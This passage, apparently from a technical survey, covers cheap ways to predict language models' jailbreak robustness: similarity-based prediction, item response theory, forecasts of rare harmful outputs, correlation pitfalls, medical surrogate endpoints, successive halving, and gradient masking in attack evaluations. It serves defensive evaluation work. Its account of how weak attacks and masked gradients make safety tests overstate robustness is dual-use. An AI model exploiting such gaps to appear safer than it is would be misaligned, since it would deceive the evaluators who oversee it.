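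Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measure similarity from the models' answers alone, so their method also works on commercial models. They send the same $m$ prompts, or *probes*, to every model. A separate embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. If $\mu_{ij}$ is the average list for model $i$'s answers to probe $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $k$ is

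$$D_{ik}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\mu_{ij}-\mu_{kj}\|^2}.$$

Suppose there are two probes, and an embedding turns every refusal into $(1,0)$ and every helpful answer into $(0,1)$. Model A refuses both probes, model B refuses one, and model C answers both. The distance from A to B is 1, and the distance from A to C is about 1.41. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and also reflect an answer's topic and style.

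A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, then places the models as points in a space with eight dimensions so that the distances between the points match $D$ as closely as possible. To predict a new model's attack success rate, Helm and colleagues find the five nearest models that somebody has already tested and average their rates $y_i$:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\in\text{nearest five}}y_i.$$

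If the neighbours' rates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 45%, the prediction is 30%. The probes are attacks themselves, so the tester can also count the share $s$ that succeed on the new model. The *Ensemble* method combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{ens}}=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\hat{y}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ comes from tests on the models with known results.

Helm and colleagues collected answers from 82 models, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used 79 of them for prediction. The reference result was each model's success rate on a fixed set of 2,622 prompts. In each of 200 random splits, they treated 50 models as already tested and 29 as new, and tried to identify which new models were in the most vulnerable quarter.

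They scored the methods by *precision*, the share of flagged models that belong in that quarter, and *recall*, the share of models in that quarter that the method flags. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.25 for guessing. Ensemble reached 0.94 with 50 probes, about 98% fewer than the full set, and 0.84 with ten.

The similarity measure contributed little to that 0.94. With 50 probes, the direct count $s$ had 84% of the weight on average, and Ensemble's average error was only 0.3 percentage points smaller than the count's. The similarity measure alone reached 0.87. Adding it to the count helped most with very few probes, when counting is unreliable. If half of all attacks succeed on a model, a count from five probes has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 probes. With five probes, Ensemble's average error was about 5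 points smaller than the count's.

The reference test is also much weaker than the suite of six attacks. Each of the 2,622 prompts is the last message of a longer jailbreak conversation, but Helm and colleagues sent only that message. At the one second per request that Beyer and colleagues measured, the whole set would take 44 minutes. The test doesn't include an attacker who changes the prompt after a refusal, so predicting its result well isn't evidence about such an attacker. 254 of the prompts are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, yet answering them apparently counts as a successful attack. The predicted level also depends heavily on the judge. The average success rate was 51.3% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases and 22.6% with a language model as judge, although the two judges ranked the models similarly.

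Averaging over neighbours also causes problems for unusual models, because the prediction can't fall outside the range of the neighbours' rates. When Helm and colleagues grouped the models by their answers, three with very low attack success rates formed a small cluster. Each has at most two neighbours from that cluster, so at least three of its five neighbours are less robust models, which raise its predicted rate. Overstating a robust model's vulnerability is the safer mistake, but a new model that is more vulnerable than all earlier ones would look safer than it is.

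Candidates in screening are usually much more alike than these 79 models. Helm and colleagues came closer to that situation by comparing 100 versions of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their system prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. Ensemble reached 0.62 with five probes and 0.86 with 50, so the method still worked, but less well than across different models.

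### Item response theory

Helm and colleagues compared their method with *item response theory*, which exam designers use to score people who have answered different questions. The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each test item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability of a safe answer is

$$P_{mj}=\sigma(\theta_m-b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

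A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 1, and an 88% chance of passing one with a difficulty of −1. If one model passes seven of ten difficult items and another passes seven of ten easy ones, the first gets the higher ability estimate, although their raw scores are equal.

With ten or more probes, the Rasch model predicted attack success rates better than the similarity measure alone. A combination of Rasch, similarity and counting had the smallest error of any probe-based method, regardless of the number of probes. With five probes, its average error was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for Rasch alone.

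A better version of item response theory might have done better still. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 192 models, some with about a trillion parameters, to eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items). The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and their data contradicted this on every benchmark. They therefore gave each item a *discrimination* $a_j$, which varied about tenfold within each benchmark:

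$$P_{mj}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big).$$

The formula also shows how much a tester can learn from an item. Its *Fisher information* is

$$I_j=a_j^2\,P_{mj}(1-P_{mj}).$$

An item with $a_j=2$ gives information of 1 when the model has an even chance of passing it, but only 0.08 when the model would pass it 98% of the time. An *adaptive test* estimates the model's ability after each answer and chooses the most informative item next, so different models get different items.

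About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. They also gave nearly the same model rankings as the full benchmarks, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how many items an adaptive test needs to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark on models left out of the fitting. The table compares the adaptive test with a random selection of the same number of items.

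| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing reduced the number of items by at least 80% wherever it reached 0.90, but its advantage over random selection varied greatly. On HarmBench, random items did slightly better. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90, while the adaptive test fell short with more than 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, however, found adaptive items better than random ones on three benchmarks, including HarmBench. They mainly compared errors in predicted scores rather than rankings, which may explain part of the difference. A team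 should probably try random selection first because it needs no fitted model.

A short test can at best reproduce the full benchmark, including its faults. Models that refused more of the harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal. The correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was −0.67, and it was even stronger for similar benchmarks. A team that keeps the checkpoints with the fewest harmful answers may therefore be selecting models that refuse too much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also stress that reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety after release.

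These studies shorten tests that use one reply per item, which already need fairly little compute. Shortening a suite of attacks could save much more. Running the suite of six attacks on only ten well-chosen requests would cut the time from 144 hours to under five. But neither study tested this, and the requests that best separate models in ordinary use may not be the ones that separate them under attack.

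### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When every candidate model refuses every test request, counting failures doesn't help rank them. They may still differ, because one might comply once in a hundred tries and another once in a million. Several groups have tried to estimate these small probabilities without the huge samples needed to observe the failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. Each prompt has an *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

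$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the curve from the ten highest probabilities in a small test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time and one in 1,000 works at least 1% of the time. The negative logarithms of these rates are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in prompts divides the negative logarithm by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 3.07 and 2.05, or rates of 4.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that one prompt in 100,000 would work about one time in eight, although the worst prompt in the test probably worked only about once in a hundred tries.

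Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large.

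Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a tester with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would produce that term more than half the time. In all the tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, or users whose prompts differ from the developer's.

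Other forecasts concern repeated tries at the same requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the success rate after 1,000 tries per request from only 100. The obvious method is to take each request's observed success rate as its true probability, but then a request with no success in 100 tries appears impossible for ever. Their method, SABER, assumes instead that the probabilities follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. The success rate after $N$ tries is then approximately

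$$\text{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $n$ is the number of tries in the small test and $a$ describes how many requests have very small probabilities. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and $a=0.3$, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%.

Across three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Most of the true rates were above 85%, so the results may not hold for very robust models. The rate the formula predicts approaches 100% as $N$ grows, so it can't describe a model that never complies with some requests, however often the attacker tries.

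A team with access to a model's internals can estimate very small probabilities more directly. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. The tester samples from the unsafe version and weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate for the original model is $100\times0.0005/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

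This estimate applies to one prompt at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents it as a complement to work on rare outputs across many inputs, and distinguishes both from forecasting. In screening, such estimates could separate two checkpoints that both score 0% on plain requests. None of these studies has checked whether the estimates would rank checkpoints in the same order as a suite of strong attacks.

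## What a correlation allows a developer to conclude

Most studies of robustness proxies report a correlation, such as the 0.94 between scores on plain requests and scores on the suite of six attacks. To use a correlation to decide which of twenty new checkpoints to keep, a developer needs the right measure of agreement and several further assumptions.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a team has run both tests on $n$ models, and model $i$ has the proxy score $x_i$ and the reference score $y_i$. *Pearson's correlation* measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

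$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. *Spearman's correlation* applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it simplifies to

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

*Kendall's correlation* compares the models two at a time. If the tests put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

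$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

*Precision among the top $K$* is the share of the proxy's $K$ best models that are also among the reference test's $K$ best. It can differ greatly from the correlations. Suppose the two tests rank twenty models identically, except that the proxy swaps the top three with the next three, keeping the order within each group. Spearman's correlation is 0.96 and Kendall's is 0.91, but a team that keeps only the proxy's top three loses all three of the best models. If the proxy instead ranked the top three correctly and the other seventeen in reverse order, its Spearman correlation would be −0.23, but the team would keep the three best models.

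*Calibration* concerns levels instead of order. A prediction $\hat y$ is calibrated if, among models with the same prediction, the average reference score equals that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid\hat y=v\,]=v.$$

If a formula predicts an average attack success rate of 30% across ten checkpoints and the suite measures an average of 45%, the formula is badly calibrated, even if it ranks the checkpoints well. A formula that predicts the overall average for every model is calibrated but can't rank them.

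A team that wants to rank all its candidates should look at Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. To choose finalists, it needs the precision among the top few, or how often the best model is among them. It should also check how much worse the finalists are when the best model is left out, since the fourth-best model may be almost as good as the best. To predict a model's score on the later test, the team needs calibrated predictions with a small typical error on models it didn't use to fit the formula. A high Pearson correlation only shows that a straight line fits the models already tested. Beyer and colleagues report all three correlations, but a team can't calculate from them how often the best model would reach the final three.

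### The argument for screening

The case for dropping candidates on the strength of a cheap test has four premises:

1. On past models, the proxy and the reference test gave much the same order.
2. The new candidates resemble those models.
3. Choosing candidates by their proxy scores does not weaken the link.
4. The reference test measures what the developer cares about.

If all four conditions hold, the candidates with the best proxy scores probably include the most robust ones. A published correlation is evidence only that the proxy agreed with the later test on past models, and even that evidence can be less precise than it looks.

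### How well past results establish the link

A correlation calculated from a few models is itself an estimate. If the models are independent and both scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is approximately

$$\tanh\!\left(\text{arctanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

A measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.96 with twenty models, and 0.09 to 0.99 with five. Real collections of models are less informative than their size suggests, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same few originals.

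The scores are also estimates, and they are poor ones for robust models because a small test often finds no failures. If all twenty of a team's checkpoints failed 1% of the time, about twelve would show no failures on a 50-prompt test, and the team would have to choose its three finalists from those twelve at random.

A score of zero also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. The highest rate that would still produce no failures in $n$ prompts at least 5% of the time is

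$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

or roughly $3/n$. That is 5.8% for 50 prompts and 1.0% for 300.

If one checkpoint fails 1% of the time and another fails 2%, a test with 50 prompts each ranks them correctly only 47% of the time, ties them 35% of the time, and reverses them 18% of the time. With 300 prompts each, the ranking is correct about 80% of the time. A developer using a test of ordinary size can therefore easily miss a doubling of the failure rate, which is an important difference.

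### When the new candidates differ from the old ones

Proxies often work on one collection of models and fail on another. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) tested 13 zero-cost proxies on 28 tasks, each of which pairs a family of network designs with a dataset. The proxies were meant to predict performance on ordinary inputs. Almost all did well on the family containing the 6,466 networks in Lukasik and colleagues' robustness study, but on some tasks from another family they did poorly on average. Only a few proxies did well on most tasks, and several of the others did worse on average than counting a network's parameters or arithmetic operations.

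A proxy can also correlate with the result it is meant to predict only because it reflects one obvious difference between models. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings that included depth, width and learning rate. They wanted to predict the *generalization gap*, which is how much worse a classifier does on new images than on its training images. In their data, a measure that ordered networks perfectly by depth but was otherwise random would have a Kendall correlation of 0.362. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they calculated it only among networks that differed in a single setting and then averaged over the settings. A team whose candidates all had the same depth would learn nothing from this measure. Similarly, a proxy that only distinguishes well-defended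 model families from badly defended ones would rank a mixed collection of chat models well but be useless for comparing twenty checkpoints of one model.

Even an average over controlled comparisons can hide failures, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) showed in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, using CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. Each experimental setting compared two groups of networks that differed in one respect, for instance three layers instead of two. If $C$ is the measure and $G$ the generalization gap, and a prime marks the second network of a pair, the *sign error* in a setting is

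$$\text{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\text{sgn}(G'-G)\cdot\text{sgn}(C'-C)\big].$$

A measure's sign error is the share of pairs for which it predicts the wrong direction of change, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Dziugaite and colleagues found that each of the 24 measures had a sign error of 1 in at least one setting, meaning that it was wrong about every pair.

Averaging makes such a failure hard to see. A proxy with a sign error of 0.05 in nine settings and 1 in the tenth averages 0.145, which corresponds to a fairly high Kendall correlation of 0.71. If the team's candidates differ in exactly what the tenth setting varies, the proxy will rank them in reverse.

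The worst setting is a severe standard, and some of the measures had low errors in most settings. Most coped well with a change in the amount of training data, while changes in depth defeated many of them. A team doesn't need a proxy that works everywhere. It needs one that works for the differences among its own candidates, so if those differ in the number of safety training steps, it should look for a correlation among models that differ in that respect. (Both studies concern ordinary accuracy. Nobody seems to have done a comparable analysis for attack success rates.)

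New candidates may also resemble the old models but vary much less. This lowers the correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same, an effect that statisticians call *restriction of range*. If the proxy scores of the new candidates have $u$ times the standard deviation of the old ones, and the relation is linear with the same scatter around the line, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

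A correlation of 0.9 between a proxy and the later test falls to about 0.72 when the candidates vary half as much, and to 0.46 when they vary a quarter as much. The differences between candidates shrink while the scatter stays the same. For normally distributed scores, the drop from 0.9 to 0.72 reduces the share of candidate pairs that the proxy ranks correctly from 86% to about 76%.

This probably affects most screening, because a developer's candidates are usually much more alike than the models researchers used to validate the proxy.

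### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The most worrying new candidates are those made with a new training method, because the method may change the proxy score without changing robustness as much. Medical researchers face the same problem with *surrogate endpoints*, which are early or cheap measurements, such as cholesterol, that replace the outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack.

The standard warning comes from drugs for irregular heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with certain irregular beats have almost four times the risk of death from heart complications. Three new drugs suppressed these beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them before anyone had checked whether they prevented deaths. When a trial finally compared two of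 the drugs with a placebo in patients who had had a heart attack, 63 patients on the drugs died, against 26 on the placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the group sizes as 755 and 743. The irregular beats predicted a higher risk of death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not save lives.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter requirement than correlation. If a trial finds that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, this should be valid evidence that it has no effect on the true outcome either. To meet this requirement, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Leaving out the timing of events, which Prentice includes, the main criterion for a surrogate $S$, a true outcome $T$ and a treatment $Z$ is

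$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S).$$

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, or this criterion would be useless.

For a chat model, $S$ is the proxy score, $T$ is the result of the attack suite and $Z$ is the training method. The criterion requires that two checkpoints with the same proxy score have the same expected suite result, even if they were trained with different methods. The table shows an invented case in which the criterion fails.

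| Training method | Plain requests | Suite of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3% | 30% |
| Old | 4% | 40% |
| Old | 5% | 50% |
| New | 1% | 40% |
| New | 1.5% | 60% |
| New | 2% | 80% |

Within each method, the correlation is exactly 1. But the new method mostly teaches the model to refuse plainly worded requests, so its suite result is 40 times its plain score, compared with ten times for the old method. The new method improves the average plain score from 4% to 1.5% but worsens the average suite result from 40% to 60%. A team that keeps the three checkpoints with the lowest plain scores will keep all the new ones and drop the most robust of the six.

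*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes the same argument with a graph of two lines with different slopes, and gives a real example in which the effect on heart disease depends on the treatment. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart disease. Evidence that cholesterol is a good surrogate for one class of drugs therefore doesn't carry over to another. Prentice likewise did not expect any surrogate to work for every treatment.

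*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls the criterion conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that a trial can reveal an effect that bypasses the surrogate but can hardly prove that no such effect exists. The criterion also covers only whether the treatments differ, not by how much.

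Developers are in a better position than doctors, because they can run the reference test on a few checkpoints within days instead of following patients for years. In the invented case, the relation found for the old method predicts suite results of 10%, 15% and 20% for the three finalists, but the team measures 40%, 60% and 80%. The team will notice that the proxy has failed only if it compares these results with the predictions instead of simply releasing the best finalist. It can then go back to the checkpoints it dropped.

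Fleming and DeMets consider surrogates useful in early trials, for deciding whether a treatment is promising enough to justify a large trial, but unsuitable as the main result of that large trial except in rare cases. The same approach seems right for robustness proxies.

### What happens when the team picks the best score

The highest proxy score among many candidates usually overstates that candidate's robustness. Each score depends partly on robustness and partly on luck, so a team that picks the highest score tends to select for good luck as well as robustness.

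A normal model shows the size of the effect. Express both scores in standard deviations from the average of all candidates, with higher meaning more robust. If the correlation is $r$, a candidate with proxy score $x$ has the expected reference score

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\,]=rx.$$

The candidate with the highest proxy score out of 20 is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the average on the proxy. On the reference test, it is expected to be only $1.87r$ standard deviations above the average, where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the reference test. This is 1.68 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.34 for 0.72.

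Suppose the suite's attack success rates average 60% across the candidates, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team that took the winner's proxy score at face value would expect a rate of 41%, but with a correlation of 0.72, the expected rate is 47%. The winner is still much better than a random candidate, so screening has helped, but its proxy score overstates its robustness by about 5 points. With 100 candidates, the overstatement grows to about 7 points, because a larger field makes an extremely lucky score more likely.

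In this model, a candidate with a given proxy score has the same expected reference score whether or not the team selects it. The correlation is lower among the finalists than among all candidates because the finalists have similar proxy scores, so the team should ignore the proxy once it has their reference results. Unlike selection, training models to score well on the proxy can change the relation between the two tests.

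### From the reference test to real attacks

The final premise concerns a second link, between the reference test and what happens after release. Two strong links do not guarantee a strong connection between the ends of the chain. If the proxy has a correlation of $r_1$ with the reference test, and the reference test has a correlation of $r_2$ with real robustness, the correlation between the proxy and real robustness can lie anywhere in the range

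$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with a reference test, and the reference test has a correlation of 0.9 with actual robustness, then the proxy's correlation with actual robustness is at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, it could be zero or even slightly negative. This would happen if the proxy and the reference test correlated mainly because of something unrelated to robustness. For example, if both use the same judge and the judge misclassifies long replies as harmful, both will give better scores to checkpoints that write short replies.

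A developer can measure $r_1$ but can rarely measure $r_2$, because nobody has a record of every attack that people will try after release. The case for this premise therefore depends on how well the suite covers the team's threat model.

### Successive halving

A team that doubts the link between its proxy and the suite can screen with a small part of the suite itself. *Successive halving* is a method for deciding how much testing each candidate gets. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to the choice of training settings. The algorithm works as follows:

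1. Divide the total budget equally among the rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's budget equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by their results so far and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

Sixteen candidates take four rounds. If the team can run its suite of attacks on 1,280 requests in total, it can use 320 per round.

| Round | Candidates | New requests for each | Requests so far for each |
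|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 140 |
| 4 | 2 | 160 | 300 |

The procedure tests the two finalists on all 300 requests and half the candidates on only 20. At the 1,731 seconds per request that Beyer and colleagues measured, it takes about 615 GPU hours. Running the full suite on all 16 candidates would take about 2,308.

The risk is that the best candidate does badly in an early round. Let $\nu_i$ be the final loss of the $i$-th best candidate, and let $\gamma(t)$ be the most by which any candidate's score after $t$ units of testing can differ from its final value. The order of the best candidate and candidate $i$ is certain to be right once

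$$\nu_i-\nu_1>2\gamma(t).$$

To guarantee that two checkpoints with true rates of 22% and 34% are ranked correctly, each estimate has to be within 6 points of the true rate. After 20 requests the standard error of each estimate is 9 to 11 points, so a direct comparison would often put them in the wrong order. But the first round only has to keep the best checkpoint in the top eight of 16, which is much easier than ranking it first.

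Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that the best candidate wins if the budget $B$ for $n$ candidates satisfies

$$B>2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\,\max_{i\ge2}\; i\left(1+\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_i-\nu_1}{2}\right)\right).$$

Here $\gamma^{-1}(a)$ is the amount of testing after which every score stays within $a$ of its final value. Close rivals need a lot of testing, but they have a small $i$, because few other candidates remain by the time the algorithm has to separate them from the best one. The developer can't check this condition in advance, because it depends on the final scores. When requests are sampled at random, the error also has no strict limit, so the best candidate's survival can be very likely but not certain.

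Successive halving is riskier when the developer cuts back on training instead of requests. A random sample of requests gives an unbiased estimate that gets more precise as the sample grows, but a partly trained model's score may not reflect its final quality. For example, a classifier trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks late in training. An early round would keep such a classifier and might drop one that learns more slowly but ends up more robust.

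With a fixed budget, a team can test many candidates briefly or a few at length. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) explain that longer tests are better when scores take a long time to settle or candidates end up close together. If bad candidates can be identified quickly, it is better to start with many. Developers usually don't know which case applies, so the Hyperband algorithm divides the budget among several versions of successive halving. For example, if it keeps the best third in each round and allows at most 81 units of training per candidate, the version with the most candidates starts 81 of them on one unit each, while the version with the fewest gives five candidates all 81 units. Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives at finding good training settings. But they tested ordinary performance rather than robustness,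 and a team whose candidates are all versions of one model probably needs fewer candidates and longer tests, because their scores are likely to be close.

### The cost of screening twenty checkpoints

For the team with twenty checkpoints and 300 requests, each finalist adds about 144 GPU hours to the time for the plain requests. The table shows the total time for different numbers of finalists and the approximate probability that they include the most robust checkpoint, calculated from the normal model for correlations of 0.9 and 0.72.

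| Finalists | GPU hours | Best one kept, correlation 0.9 | Best one kept, correlation 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 58% | 36% |
| 3 | 434 | 88% | 67% |
| 6 | 867 | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 1,444 | over 99% | 96% |
| 20 (no screening) | 2,885 | 100% | 100% |

With three finalists, the team saves about 85% of the computation. If the published correlation of 0.9 applied to its checkpoints, the best checkpoint would be missing from the finalists about one time in eight. If the checkpoints vary half as much as the models in the published study, that happens about one time in three. Six finalists reduce that risk to about one in seven and still save 70% of the computation.

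Missing the best checkpoint may not matter much if the next one is nearly as good. With a correlation of 0.72, the checkpoint the proxy ranks highest is on average about half a standard deviation worse than the best one, or 5 points of attack success rate in the earlier example. Whether testing two more finalists is worth another 289 GPU hours depends on the price of computing and the harm from a weaker model.

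Testing the finalists takes almost all of the time, so the team can use a much slower proxy. The embedding attack takes five seconds per request instead of one, but with three finalists it raises the total only from 434 to 441 hours. For a team with three finalists, raising the proxy's correlation from 0.72 to 0.9 would help slightly more than doubling the number of finalists. Doubling adds about 433 hours, so the team could spend up to 260 extra seconds per request on the better proxy before doubling the finalists took less time.

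The team doesn't know which column of the table applies to it, and testing only the finalists won't show whether it dropped a better checkpoint. It could give one of its six places to a checkpoint chosen at random from those the proxy ranked low. If that checkpoint does about as badly on the suite as the proxy suggested, that is some evidence that the link between the proxy and the suite holds. If it beats the other five, the team has good reason to test more of the checkpoints it was about to drop.

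## How a cheap test can overstate robustness

If the judge makes no mistakes, a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. Suppose 90 of 100 images have an altered version, within the attacker's limit, that a classifier gets wrong. An attack that finds such a version for only 45 of them leaves 55 images correctly labelled. The tester measures a robust accuracy of 55%, although the true figure is 10%.

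In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the asymmetry that lets a cheap test overstate robustness. One successful attack within the threat model proves that a defence has a weakness, but the defender has to show that no such attack exists. A failed attack doesn't show this, because a different attack might succeed.

When a team only wants to rank candidate models, a weak attack does little harm as long as it misses about the same share of weaknesses in each. It misleads the team when a property of one model makes the attack fail more often without making that model more robust.

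### Attacks that no user could carry out

The embedding attack is a hard case for this rule because it changes the numbers inside a model instead of the text a user types. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the attack, so a success proves a weakness. If people can reach the model only through a chat window, the attack is outside the threat model, and its success is useful only as far as it has correlated with the success of realistic attacks in the past. In the tests by Beyer and colleagues, the embedding attack predicted the suite's results well, but not perfectly. So a developer can reject a chat model because it answers plain harmful requests, but not solely because an embedding attack succeeds against it.

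A failed embedding attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack is only a search and can miss embeddings that produce a harmful reply. A proof that no such embeddings exist would also cover every text of the same length, since each text corresponds to some set of embeddings.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient doesn't point towards a weakness. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate whether to brighten or darken the pixel. But a change of 8 brightness steps in the right direction still moves most pixels to a different multiple, so the weakness remains even though the attack can't find it.

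Rounding can have the same effect. Defensive distillation, an early defence, makes a classifier extremely confident. If the raw score for the right label exceeds the others by 100, the probability of a wrong label is about $e^{-100}$, and the computer rounds the probability of the right one to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) measured a robust accuracy of 95% for this defence with the original attack and 1% with an attack that used the raw scores.

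Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of them relied on useless gradients. Some broke the gradient with steps like rounding, some made it random, and some made it vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues built adaptive attacks for each type. If $g$ is a rounding step and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can run the whole defence but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there:

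$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacks on random defences averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences that relied on gradient masking broke completely, with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

Later adaptive evaluations, including recent ones, have generally found defences to be much weaker than their original tests suggested. Masking has also appeared unintentionally. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a remarkable degree of it in image classifiers that contain no rounding or similar step.

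Language models may have a related problem. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them one after another. An attack based on GCG failed to degrade their performance within 50 search steps. The diffusion models' gradients were at least as large as those of ordinary language models but too inconsistent for the search to follow. The paper claims resistance only to short attacks of this kind and leaves open whether longer or better-adapted attacks would succeed.

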